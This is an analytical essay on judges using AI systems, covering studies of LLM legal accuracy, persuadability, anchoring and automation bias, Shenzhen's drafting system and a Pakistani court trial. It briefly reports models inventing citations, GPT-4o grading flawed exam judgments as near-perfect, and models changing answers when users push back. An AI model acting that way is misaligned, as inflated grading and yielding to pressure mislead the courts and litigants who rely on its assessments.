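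GPT-5 had an easier task than a judge's adviser usually has. Its file contained every statute and case it needed, along with both sides' arguments, and the question had two possible answers. The file was also out of date, because the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the file and asked whether Kansas had a cap, it said yes each time. Relying on the file suited the experiment, but a judge would want to be warned that the file was outdated.

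### Hard cases and the better advocate

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested models on questions on which good judges had disagreed, whereas Klerman and Spamann built their problem to have one answer. The study used 15 appeal rulings, each with at least one dissent, taking five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty model set-ups, some of which were the same model given different amounts of time to reason, then acted as judges and picked a winner.

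Suttle and Lillis wanted to know how far the result depended on who had argued the case. A judge has to be open to persuasion, since otherwise the hearing is pointless, but should not simply side with the better advocate. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so that over many trials each would argue the stronger side about as often as the other. Any remaining difference in how often two advocates won therefore came from the quality of their arguments. For each pair they calculated:

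$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for each advocate, and n is the number of contests between them. The result is 0 if they win equally often, 0.25 if one wins three-quarters of the time and 0.5 if one always wins.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on which model was judging. In the most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won 63% of the time before the least persuadable judge and 90% before the most persuadable. When the large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) judged that pair, the stronger advocate won between 66% and 79% of the time.

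The study had no human judges, so its figures don't show that models are easier to sway than people. Arguments that contain better law ought to win more often, and Suttle and Lillis found some sign that content mattered. An advocate did slightly better when it had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. But when two law graduates compared pairs of arguments, neither ranked GPT-4o as the weakest advocate, although the models acting as judges consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings are an unreliable measure of quality too.

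The order of the arguments is easier to assess because it has no legal significance. Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates with the order of the two sides' arguments swapped. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. The 11% figure, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, may be due to chance, because the model departed from its usual answer about as often when given no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer at least 95% of the time without arguments, but swapping their order changed its decision in 16% to 18% of trials.

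A low persuadability score can also be misleading, because it doesn't necessarily reflect independent judgment. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest score of all when set to minimal reasoning. Its decision also changed in 58% of trials when the arguments swapped places. It seems to have had trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones, so its choices were close to random.

Suttle and Lillis asked each model to decide a case without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% to 18% of trials when the argument came as part of a fresh question, and in 55% to 66% when it came as a reply to the model's earlier answer. GPT-5.1 changed its answer in 6% to 11% of trials when the argument came as a reply. If the judge in the supply case objects to the system's advice on the cap and the system changes its answer, the change may have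 more to do with how its developers trained it to treat users than with the meaning of "wilful default".

Both sides in a commercial case usually have good lawyers, which should narrow the gap between advocates, though it won't always. If a multinational supplier faces a family-owned manufacturer, the supplier's brief may well be better, and an AI recommendation based on both briefs could favor the supplier for that reason while appearing neutral to the judge.

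### The Polish procurement exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, such as a company's complaint that a public body wrongly rejected its bid. Of the bodies in these studies, it is the closest to a commercial court. Candidates for the Chamber answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment in an invented case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. Each model had a system for searching statutes and past rulings, which the human candidates did not have. The real examiners marked the models' judgments, and so did GPT-4o.

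| Model | Multiple-choice test | Judgment, marked by examiners | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37/100 | 88/100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30/100 | 90/100 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8/100 | 85/100 |

Claude 4 Sonnet ran out of time after 30 questions and got 20 of them right. The pass mark for the judgment was 50, but any fundamental error meant failure regardless of the score. All three judgments contained such errors and received zero for their use of legal provisions.

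The examiners' criticisms are more informative than the scores. GPT-4.1 cited rulings that had little to do with the case, confused the content of a bid with its supporting documents, and "invented a problem not present in the case". Claude 4 Sonnet reached a largely correct result but cited articles that do not exist and contradicted itself. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal and ruled on claims nobody had made. Yet GPT-4.1's text had the form and tone of a real ruling, and one examiner said "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully." At first, even the examiners thought the judgments looked sound.

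GPT-4o missed this, although it had the marking criteria and a correct analysis of the case. It gave each judgment 28 out of 30 points for legal provisions, while the examiners gave zero. GPT-4o would have falsely reassured a court that used it to check another system's recommendation.

The models did far better on the formal requirements of procurement appeals. Karp and colleagues tested them on 101 past cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body. GPT-4.1 was right 98.6% of the time on average. These questions resemble rules because they can be answered from a few facts in the file.

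*JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study, found a similar weakness in the use of statutes. It tested ten general-purpose models on traffic accident lawsuits, divided into the steps a judge would follow. In the simple cases, Gemini 3 Pro included the right type of claim among its top three guesses 98% of the time. When it had to name the exact statutory articles behind the judgment, it scored 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.36. The scoring is strict, since a court may cite one article where another would have done as well. These are not commercial cases, but commercial judges also have to identify the right provision from the facts.

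Only one model, GPT-4.1, took both the exam and the car accident test, and it did badly in each. Karp and colleagues did not test GPT-5, so nobody can tell from these studies how much of the difference between the exam results and GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident is due to better models and how much to an easier task. The task must account for some of it, because choosing between two states' laws with all the sources at hand takes less skill than finding the relevant provisions, applying them to each complaint and explaining the result.

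### Reading contracts

The recommendation on the cap concerns the meaning of two words in a contract. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the American law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argue that language models can help judges with such questions. According to Posner and Saran's summary, Arbel and Hoffman gave several models disputed contract terms, including one from a royalty agreement that had gone to New York's highest court in *Ellington v EMI Music* (2014). The models interpreted "other affiliates" as including companies that became affiliates after the parties signed.

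The court had held the opposite, that the phrase covered only existing affiliates, because nothing in the contract extended it to future ones. The models' reading is natural, and a dissenting judge might have adopted it. But courts use legal presumptions to read contracts, and these can override the words' ordinary meaning. A model that is good at ordinary meaning may therefore give the wrong legal answer, or at least one that the court with authority over the question has rejected.

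Arbel and Hoffman also measured how close different readings were to a disputed term. A model can convert a phrase into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and phrases with similar uses get similar numbers. They found that "heavy rainfall" was closer than "burst pipe" to the word "flood" in an insurance policy. The same method could compare "wilful default" with "diverting goods for a higher price" and "destroying goods out of spite". The result would show how people tend to use the words in the texts the model learned from, but not which risks this supplier and this manufacturer agreed to share.

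A US federal appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, made a similar proposal in *Snell v United Specialty Insurance* (2024). One question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under a business's liability insurance. The court decided the case on another ground. Newsom agreed with the decision but wrote separately to suggest that judges might consult language models about ordinary meaning, alongside dictionaries and other aids. That suits a word like "landscaping" better than "wilful default", a lawyers' phrase with a history in the case law.

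Several studies, three of which Posner and Saran describe, have found that AI models can answer questions inconsistently. Choi found that models are very sensitive to the phrasing of a legal question and often disagree with one another. Waldon and colleagues found that slight changes in wording could produce markedly different answers, and they also doubt that models' training text reflects ordinary language. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked three models from 2024 the same questions, with the randomness setting at zero, and some gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions.

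Newer models appear more consistent. In Suttle and Lillis's tests without arguments, which drew partly on the same collection of American cases, the large commercial models gave their most common answer 89% to 97% of the time. GPT-5 gave the same answer every time on the car accident problem, even after Posner and Saran reworded its instructions. But most of that problem's difficulty came from keeping track of who lived where, and a disputed contract term is a better test of whether wording matters.

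The judge in the supply case could ask whether the supplier "deliberately broke its promise to deliver" or whether it "made a commercial decision to reallocate stock". Both phrases describe the same conduct, but they invite different answers. It is therefore sensible to ask the question in several ways and to change the order of the parties' arguments. If the answer changes, the recommendation has little support. A consistent answer may still be wrong, as it was every time GPT-4.1 applied the Wyoming rule.

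### The argument from accuracy

Results like GPT-5's invite the argument that if AI applies the law more accurately than judges do, judges should defer to it. Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The dispute has a legally correct answer.
2. AI reaches correct answers more often than judges do.
3. It keeps this advantage on the kind of question the judge now faces.
4. When the judge and the AI disagree, the judge is therefore more likely to be wrong.
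5. A judge should adopt whichever answer is more likely to be correct.

The argument does not apply to the ruling on the late expert report, which is discretionary and so has no single correct answer. The cap does have one, at least if one accepts Dworkin's view that even hard questions of law have right answers. But accuracy can only be measured against a known answer, and the studies obtained theirs in ways that are not available in a live dispute. Klerman and Spamann set the answer when they designed their case. Chen and colleagues took it from the judgments of Chinese courts, so a model could match those courts but could not be shown to be more accurate. Suttle and Lillis chose cases with no agreed answer.

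The second premise rests mainly on the 52% and 100% figures from the car accident study, and Posner and Saran are unsure what those figures mean. Under the South Dakota standard, a court considers where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. The official commentary says only that a shared home state is "likely" to have the strongest connection. One judge who chose the place of the accident pointed out that the car was also rented there and the passenger treated there. Posner and Saran are not sure that such a ruling is wrong. If it isn't, the only clear comparison left is the Wyoming rule, where three of 13 judges departed from the expected answer, two of them by relying on a public policy exception.

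Many of the South Dakota rulings, however, were mistaken on any view. The driver had moved to another state after the accident, but the legal test is where people lived when it happened. In 14 of the 26 rulings that the study counts as wrong, the judge's explanation treated the two parties as living in different states because of the later move. GPT-5 never made this mistake, although GPT-4o had. The judges were working quickly and without clerks, and some would surely have noticed the mistake with more time. Still, this is good evidence that a strong model can catch mistakes in a judge's reading of a file.

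Posner and Saran base another objection to calling the model a better judge on the war crimes experiment. GPT-4o decided much as the law students did, so if its decisions were better than the judges', the students' must have been better too, which Posner and Saran think is absurd. This objection is less decisive than it sounds, because students may be better than judges at applying a precedent in an hour-long exercise but worse at nearly everything else a judge does. If so, a high score on that exercise would be a poor reason to defer to a student or a model.

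The third premise is that an advantage on rules carries over to standards. GPT-5 scored the same on both, but the experimenters had chosen a standard that they thought pointed to one result. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick did worse on it than on the rule. On the split appeal decisions, where the law was open, the strong models sometimes changed their answers when the order of the arguments was switched. These studies do not show that a model is more accurate than a judge at deciding whether a supplier's efforts were "reasonable".

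The premise holds best where the law sets one measurable test. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law requires judges to consider only whether a defendant is likely to flee. A statistical model, not a language model, predicted this better than the judges did, and the researchers estimated that using it could cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. Researchers can check such predictions against what defendants later do. Commercial courts decide some questions of this kind, such as how much interest is due or whether a party met a deadline, but they also interpret terms such as "wilful default", whose meaning no later event can confirm.

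The fourth premise doesn't follow from the others as simply as it seems to. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability *a*, the judge is right with probability *j*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is:

$$\frac{a(1-j)}{a(1-j) + j(1-a)}$$

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the judge 80%, on questions with two possible answers and with independent errors, the AI will be right in 69% of their disagreements. The judge would still be right in nearly a third of them, so always deferring to the AI would replace many correct rulings with wrong ones, even though it would raise accuracy overall. The judge can usually do better by reading the AI's reasons. A judge who finds that the recommendation relies on an inapplicable case about trustees, or overlooks a clause, has a reason to reject it that the average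 accuracy rates don't reflect. If the AI instead points to a date the judge misread, the judge has a similar reason to accept its recommendation.

Some disagreements involve no error on either side. In the car accident study, the law as Klerman and Spamann understood it called for the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but only 31% of the judges applied it. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages, and that the open wording of the South Dakota standard let them act on that belief, though the numbers are too small to prove this. If so, whether those judges erred depends on whether the standard really left them that choice. A legal realist, who thinks that judges do and should consider the consequences of a ruling, might praise them. Posner and Saran lean towards that view and worry that a perfectly formal machine would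 lose something valuable.

Commercial law gives a formal approach more support than personal injury law does. The Kansas legislature imposed its cap on an accident victim who had no say in it, whereas the manufacturer in the supply case agreed to a cap and presumably paid a lower price in return. A judge who refused to apply that cap because of a general dislike of caps would be rewriting the bargain. But the parties also agreed to the words "except for wilful default", and a judge who reads those words more broadly than the AI does is still applying the contract. Calling the judge's reading an error assumes that the AI's reading is correct, which is the point in dispute.

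The last premise reduces a judgment to its outcome. Claude 4 Sonnet's exam paper failed despite getting the outcome largely right, because the examiners wanted reasons that supported it. A losing party wants such reasons too. If the supplier wins on the cap, the manufacturer will want to know why deliberately diverting its goods was not a wilful default, and the system's record on other cases does not explain that.

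## When the judge consults the AI, and how far judges follow it

A judge who wants an AI system's reasons as well as its answer has to choose when to ask for them. The judge in the supply case could read the recommendation on the cap before opening the file, or could decide about the cap alone and have the system write up the result. The order matters because people tend to hold on to the first answer they meet, including their own. There are four main sequences:

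| Sequence | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends first | The AI system proposes a result and gives reasons | The judge compares the proposal with the file | The judge accepts, changes or rejects it |
| Judge decides first | The judge reaches a result | The AI system writes reasons for that result | The judge revises the text |
| AI argues both sides | The AI system writes the best case for each party | The judge compares these with the parties' own arguments | The judge decides and writes the judgment |
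| AI checks a finished judgment | The judge decides and writes the judgment | The AI system looks for inconsistencies and weak citations | The judge corrects the text |

### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation

Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or answer on a later judgment. In a 2001 study, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked 167 US magistrate judges how much a badly injured claimant should receive. Some of the judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request had no merit because the injuries were plainly worth far more, yet the judges who ruled on it awarded 29% less on average than those who didn't. Dominguez Braswell, herself a magistrate judge, cites this research in *Invisible Judgments* (2026) and concludes that knowing about bias in the abstract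 isn't enough to prevent it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. A judge may follow a wrong recommendation, or may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025), an account of a federal judge's own tests, treats anchoring and automation bias as much the same thing. They are worth separating because distrusting the advice protects a judge against automation bias but not against anchoring. In the damages experiment, the $75,000 figure lowered the judges' awards even though they had no reason to trust it.

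*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithmic advice in criminal courts, lists experiments that found both anchoring and confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for a view one already holds, in jurors and professional judges. It also cites evidence that judges simplify decisions by using fewer factors than they say they do. In US trademark cases, courts say they weigh up to 13 factors to decide whether consumers would confuse two brands, but a 2006 study by Beebe found that only two seemed to matter, the similarity of the marks and how close the goods were. In a 1975 study, judges setting bail said they considered many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges were therefore using other people's advice as a shortcut long before AI, and a written recommendation from an AI gives them another way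 to do so.

### When the AI recommends first

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues at Stanford tested this sequence on debt claims in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*. When a defendant does not respond, the court can enter a default judgment for the claimant. In California, defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check the claim. Among 100 cases in which a California court had granted default judgment, the researchers found four with defects that should have prevented any judgment. In four more, the court should have reduced the sum, and 37 needed corrected papers before judgment.

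Their tool checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the claimant sued within four years of the last payment. For each requirement, it retrieves the relevant pages of the file, and a language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables. A program checks that each extract appears in the file and discards any that don't. The model then writes its recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that links to the extracts.

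Sixty-six law students took 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Chance decided who worked with the tool. On average, the students who had it were right 4.9 percentage points more often and spent 26% less time on each requirement. The results differed from one requirement to another, as these four show:

| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
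|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% |

On the payment date, students with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone, so they were probably not just copying it. On the last requirement, they caught 18 of 19 mismatches, while the unaided students caught 11, but they also rejected more valid requests, which cancelled out the gain.

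These averages don't show how strong automation bias was, because Worledge and colleagues report only how often the students were right overall, not what they did when the tool was wrong. The chain of ownership had a defect in nine of the 217 reviews in each group, and both groups caught five of the nine. The researchers also accept that a four-hour study cannot detect over-reliance that builds up over months, and they plan a year-long study at the court.

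The tool works well where checking an answer is quicker than finding one. If it highlights the date of the last payment, a reviewer can confirm the date in seconds. A recommendation on "wilful default" can also link to the clause and the supplier's emails, so the judge can confirm that the quotations are genuine. But genuine quotations don't establish that diverting goods for a better price falls outside the meaning of "wilful default", and checking that conclusion takes the judge nearly as much work as reaching it alone.

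### When the judge decides first

A judge who decides before consulting the AI system can't be swayed by its first answer, but can still be swayed by their own. Xavier Rodriguez's tests show unusually clearly how this can happen. He had presided over a trial about a Texas election law, with some 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He ran his drafting tests only after publishing his ruling on the claims in question, and he kept that ruling out of the documents he gave the system, so the ruling and the system's drafts could not influence each other.

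Rodriguez first asked for a full legal opinion on whether a restriction on paid canvassing around postal ballots violated free speech. The system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 12 pages, of which two or three were relevant. Some of the rest discussed parties who had already left the case. The model applied the same strict legal test as Rodriguez had, but he suspects that it did so because the plaintiffs, who argued for that test, had filed more briefs. If he is right, an AI opinion might favor a company simply because it could afford to file more.

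Rodriguez's second prompt asked only for findings of fact and told the model in detail what to look for. He found the results impressive. But the prompt asked for examples of witnesses' confusion about the restriction and for conclusions "showing how" it had limited the plaintiffs' speech, and not for evidence that witnesses had understood the restriction or had carried on as before. Rodriguez says he had to build some judgments into the prompt. This did no harm in his case, because he had already weighed the evidence on both sides. A judge who wrote such a prompt after a first impression would get ten pages of support for an untested view.

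American federal judges seldom use AI in this way for actual rulings, although LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that 7.3% of those in the Northwestern survey had used it to draft documents that stay out of the case file. The practice is routine in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) examines a court there that used a language model to generate judicial opinions, arguably the first systematic use of this kind anywhere. It found that the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning based on it, and the judge revises that reasoning into a final judgment.

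Liu and Li expect this pattern to last however much the technology improves, because judges, not machines, are accountable for the ruling. That reason seems too weak to support such a firm prediction. A judge can be accountable for a ruling and still read a recommendation before making it, as the staff who review default judgments would do with the Stanford tool. In Shenzhen, the judge's decision comes first partly because of how the software is designed.

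They also argue that the pattern may amplify judges' errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed. Writing out the reasons normally tests the decision. A judge who starts to explain why a supplier's conduct was not "wilful" may find that the explanation doesn't work, and change the result. A language model can write a fluent explanation for either result, so a judge who delegates the writing may never discover the problem. In *Technology in the Courtroom*, an article in his university's magazine, HKU Bulletin, Liu says that people with such a convenient tool may write and think less thoroughly.

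Liu and Li tested their argument in an experiment with real judges and described the evidence as "mixed". That description is more reliable than the magazine's more confident account, which says the research found that language models may reinforce judicial bias. The mechanism is plausible and fits what psychologists know about confirmation bias, but only a clearer result would establish that judges who receive machine-written reasons change their minds less often than judges who have to write their own.

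### The Shenzhen system

Shenzhen's courts extended their system to all civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024, and later to administrative and criminal ones. *从辅助办案到数智原生* (吴, 2026), a newspaper report on the courts' September 2026 white paper, describes the system's functions. When a claim arrives, the system helps check whether the court can accept it. It then extracts the parties, dates, sums and evidence from the electronic file. Before the hearing, it summarises the disputed issues and prepares an outline for the judge. Judges can also use it to search for statutes, official interpretations and reference cases.

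The system helps with drafting after the hearing. The judge must first settle the facts, the applicable law and the outcome, and the courts do not allow the system to generate a conclusion automatically. By the end of August 2026, it had helped to draft 678,000 documents. Judges can trace its legal material to a source, and it runs on a network with no connection to the internet. It logs its analysis and the points at which the judge made a decision. Those logs could show how often judges change the outcome after reading the draft, which would be better evidence of deference than a count of finished cases.

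The judge decides before the system drafts, but by then the system has already influenced the case. According to China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025), it can analyse what people say during a hearing and flag inconsistencies for the judge. Senior judge Fu Luqi described a dispute in which it flagged discrepancies between loan agreements, which she investigated, resolving the matter in a single hearing. The quick resolution is a benefit, but the system also influenced which questions the court asked.

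Dominguez Braswell calls choices like these "micro-judgments". They include which document to read first, how to order the events and how to phrase the issue, and in her view much of the deciding is done before a judge sits down to decide. In the supply case, a summary could accurately describe the dispute as being about whether a liability cap applies, or about whether a supplier may break its promises on purpose and then rely on a cap. A judge who starts from the second description is probably more likely to find wilful default, and may believe they reached that decision before getting any help from AI.

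### What the Shenzhen figures measure

The Shenzhen courts report that their average judge finished 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. Zheng, in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, adds that this was 261 above the provincial average, and that dozens more Chinese cities will introduce the system. The headline's "50% faster" is imprecise because the courts counted finished cases, and judges can finish more in a year without any one case taking less time, for example if more of the cases are simple.

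Civil and commercial judges already had the system for the second half of 2024, so the 2024 figures are also not a baseline without it. The white paper itself credits other reforms from the same period, including changes in case management, more specialised panels and efforts to motivate staff. More litigation may account for some of the increase too, since 最高人民法院 (2026), China's Supreme People's Court, reports that courts nationwide concluded 8.9% more cases in 2025.

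The increase in cases per judge is also hard to measure because the number of judges is unclear. China Daily reported that in the system's first three months, from July to September 2024, the courts finished 31% more civil and commercial cases, while the monthly average per judge rose by 48.5%, from 33 to 49. If both figures compare the same periods, about 12% fewer judges must have shared the work. For 2025, a total of 773,828 finished cases at 744 per judge implies about 1,040 judges, but China Daily had earlier counted 1,173, with an average of nearly 600 cases a year. Measured from 600, the rise to 744 is 24%. The two averages may count different things, such as cases received and cases finished, so it is unclear how much each judge's output grew until the courts explain the difference.

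None of this measures quality. The courts' closest measures are two other figures that 吴 reports. The share of rulings that parties appealed fell by 48%, and the share that a higher court changed or sent back fell by 65%. These falls are encouraging, since one would expect increases if judges had been rushing out bad rulings. But parties also appeal less when cases are simpler or the sums are smaller. And many appeals from Shenzhen's district courts go to the city's intermediate court, which built the system and also uses it. If both courts work from similar AI summaries, the higher court may be less likely to notice what a summary left out.

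To isolate the effect of the system, researchers would need courts that did not have it. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the two groups:

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

Here A is the average number of cases per judge in courts that adopted the system, and B is the average in courts that did not. If A rose by 249 and B by 150, the estimated effect would be 99 cases. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so it is poorly suited to courts that carried out several reforms at once. *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness*, a doctoral thesis by Lou (2025), applied the method to a simpler technology, the automatic transcription of hearings in Chinese courts, and found that transcription made trials more efficient. The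 spread of Shenzhen's system to other cities would allow a similar study of AI drafting, particularly if the cities start at different times.

### Arguments for both sides, and checks on a finished judgment

An AI system that argues both sides does not propose a result, so it removes the most obvious anchor on the judge's decision. In the supply case, it would write the best argument that a commercial motive falls outside "wilful default" and the best argument that knowingly breaking a promise is wilful whatever the motive. The judge would then see that a competent lawyer could make either argument. Having both arguments is useful when one party has a weak lawyer or none.

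When an AI writes an essay for each side, equal length and polish may make a hopeless argument look respectable, and one essay may contain a point that neither party raised. The order in which the judge reads them could also matter, as it did for the language models in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, though judges may not react to the same degree. A judge loses little by reading the parties' own arguments first and then using the AI text to look for gaps.

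Judges do the most work themselves when they use AI only to check a finished judgment. Sir Colin Birss, who sits in the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot, which looks for inconsistencies. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), he says the chatbot is not always right but often finds places where he could be clearer. A clerk could do the same job, but the chatbot takes seconds. Rodriguez's chambers check their drafts with a program called Clearbrief, which scores how well the cited case or evidence supports each sentence.

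The AI system can't supply the first answer or draft, because the judge has already decided the case and written the reasons. A false alarm only takes time to check, but the danger is that the system will miss an error. A judgment that misreads the cap in its second paragraph and applies that misreading for thirty pages is still consistent, so the system may report no problems, and the judge may take that as a sign that the law is right. GPT-4o gave the same kind of false reassurance about the Polish exam papers. Confirmation bias is also still possible, because a judge who has spent a week on the text may resist a valid criticism, though the system doesn't cause that bias.

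### How often judges follow bail advice

Researchers have studied judges' responses to algorithms for much longer in criminal cases than in civil ones. The tools used in criminal cases are mostly simple statistical formulas. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, combines nine factors into scores that predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released before trial. In the first randomised field trial of such advice, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the advice did not significantly change how often judges wrongly released or detained someone.

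The 70% figure does not measure deference, because a judge who would have released the defendant anyway also "follows" a recommendation to release. If judges without the tool would have matched its advice in 65% of cases, the advice would have changed only about 5% of decisions. A laboratory study in the same review measured the effect of advice more directly by recording people's predictions before and after they saw it. The participants, who were not judges, changed their predictions in 7% of cases.

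Other field evidence also suggests that algorithmic tools have limited influence on judges. Judges in several US studies often overrode the tools' recommendations, and in Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison declined over the years. One study of 62 judges found that some who overrode the algorithm outperformed it. They seemed to pick up on relevant details that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, while the less successful judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and think it should calm lawyers' fears of automation bias.

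That conclusion is fair for the tools they reviewed, but it doesn't extend easily to a recommendation on a contract. A bail score is calculated from a handful of recorded facts, and a judge who meets the defendant can reasonably think the formula has missed something. Judges have much less reason for that scepticism in a commercial case, where a language model may have read the entire file, perhaps more of it than the judge has. The model also gives arguments, which can persuade in a way that a score can't, and paragraphs ready to paste into a judgment.

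Reasons could also make judges more careful, since a judge can test an argument about "wilful default" against the contract but has no comparable way to test a score. But judges who follow advice on the cap usually cannot learn from later events how reliable it is, as they can with bail advice.

### A randomised trial with 1,559 judges

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the first large trial of language models in working courts, which took place in Pakistan. The researchers built a chatbot called JudgeGPT, unrelated to Ferrari and colleagues' article of that name. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searched about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, whose cases range from contract and land disputes to murder, into three groups. In the first, 1,197 judges received the chatbot and a course on using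 it. In the second, 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 took the general course without the chatbot.

Giving judges access to the chatbot changed little on its own. Judges who took the specific course sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had the chatbot and the general course. The specific course also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and fewer open-ended legal queries. The teachers had warned them that open-ended legal queries were the most likely to produce false answers.

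The chat records show when judges consult the chatbot if nobody imposes a sequence. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already settled the conclusion or the content and wanted the chatbot to write or edit the text, much as in Shenzhen. In another fifth, judges were apparently less cautious than Rodriguez and asked the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input.

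Mehmood and colleagues found that courts with more trained users finished more cases. In a district with the median level of exposure, where about 20% of judges had received the chatbot and the course in the first wave, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per finished case fell very slightly. The researchers also used GPT to compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the course. GPT picked the later one 59% of the time among judges with the chatbot and the specific course, and 42% of the time in the group without it. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with GPT's choices about as often as they agreed with each other.

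The increase in finished cases looks too large for how little the judges used the AI. If a fifth of the judges produced all of a 6.3% gain, each must have finished about 30% more cases. Yet they sent only around five prompts a week, while the average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month. The court statistics cover whole districts, so the researchers could only compare districts with more and fewer trained judges, not the output of individual judges. Judges volunteered for the programme, and districts with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons, although the researchers found no sign of different trends beforehand.

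The evidence on quality also has gaps. The judges submitted their own judgments as coursework, so they could have picked good ones, and it will take years to learn how many of their rulings higher courts reverse. Most importantly for deference, the trial did not give judges recommendations known to be wrong and record how often they accepted them. It shows that judges will use a language model and that training affects how they use it, but not how readily they would give up a correct view of a contract because the chatbot disagreed.

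### The supply case in two sequences

Suppose the judge in the supply case opens the AI recommendation, to apply the cap and exclude the late report, before reading the file.

Anchoring begins at once, because the judge now reads the supplier's emails with the €500,000 result in mind. When a manager writes "they'll be furious, but the other price is too good", the judge may see a commercial decision, although someone who had started with the emails might have seen a deliberate breach. Automation bias enters when the judge checks the recommendation. The judge may confirm that the cited cases exist without asking whether they concern the same wording, and may not notice that the recommendation omits how far off the trial is. Once the judge leans towards the cap, confirmation bias can lead them, for instance, to ask for more authorities that support it.

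Now suppose the judge reads the file and hears the parties first, and comes to think that "wilful" implies a wish to cause harm, which the supplier did not have. This view may be wrong, and may itself result from anchoring if the judge read the supplier's brief first and it used that definition. The judge then asks the system to write reasons why the cap applies.

The main danger here is that the draft will confirm the judge's existing view. The judge had some doubts about the definition, and the system's four well-organised pages settle them, although it would have written just as fluently for the opposite conclusion. Automation bias can still enter at the revision stage, because the judge is checking whether the draft says what was intended and may miss a misdescribed case or a fact that no witness mentioned. The danger is greater for the late report, because the judge may have decided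 to exclude it out of irritation, and the system can easily supply respectable reasons about deadlines and fairness to the supplier.

A judge who uses the second sequence can also ask for reasons for the opposite result. If the pages in favour of lifting the cap are equally convincing, the quality of the first draft was no evidence that the judge was right. For the first sequence, Dominguez Braswell suggests that the system should record the judge's tentative view before showing any analysis, and show it again at the end. The judge could then see whether the recommendation had changed the result and look for the argument that changed it. She warns that a badly designed version could harden the judge's first instinct, since people may want to defend a view they have put on record. A note that says "probably wilful default, but check how the courts have used the phrase" would leave more room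 to change course than one that says only "no cap".

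## The line between assistance and delegation

Delegation means letting someone or something else make a decision that the law assigns to the judge. A judge can delegate a ruling and still sign every page of it. A recommendation can properly change a judge's mind, since judges are supposed to respond to good arguments, as long as the judge still makes the decision.

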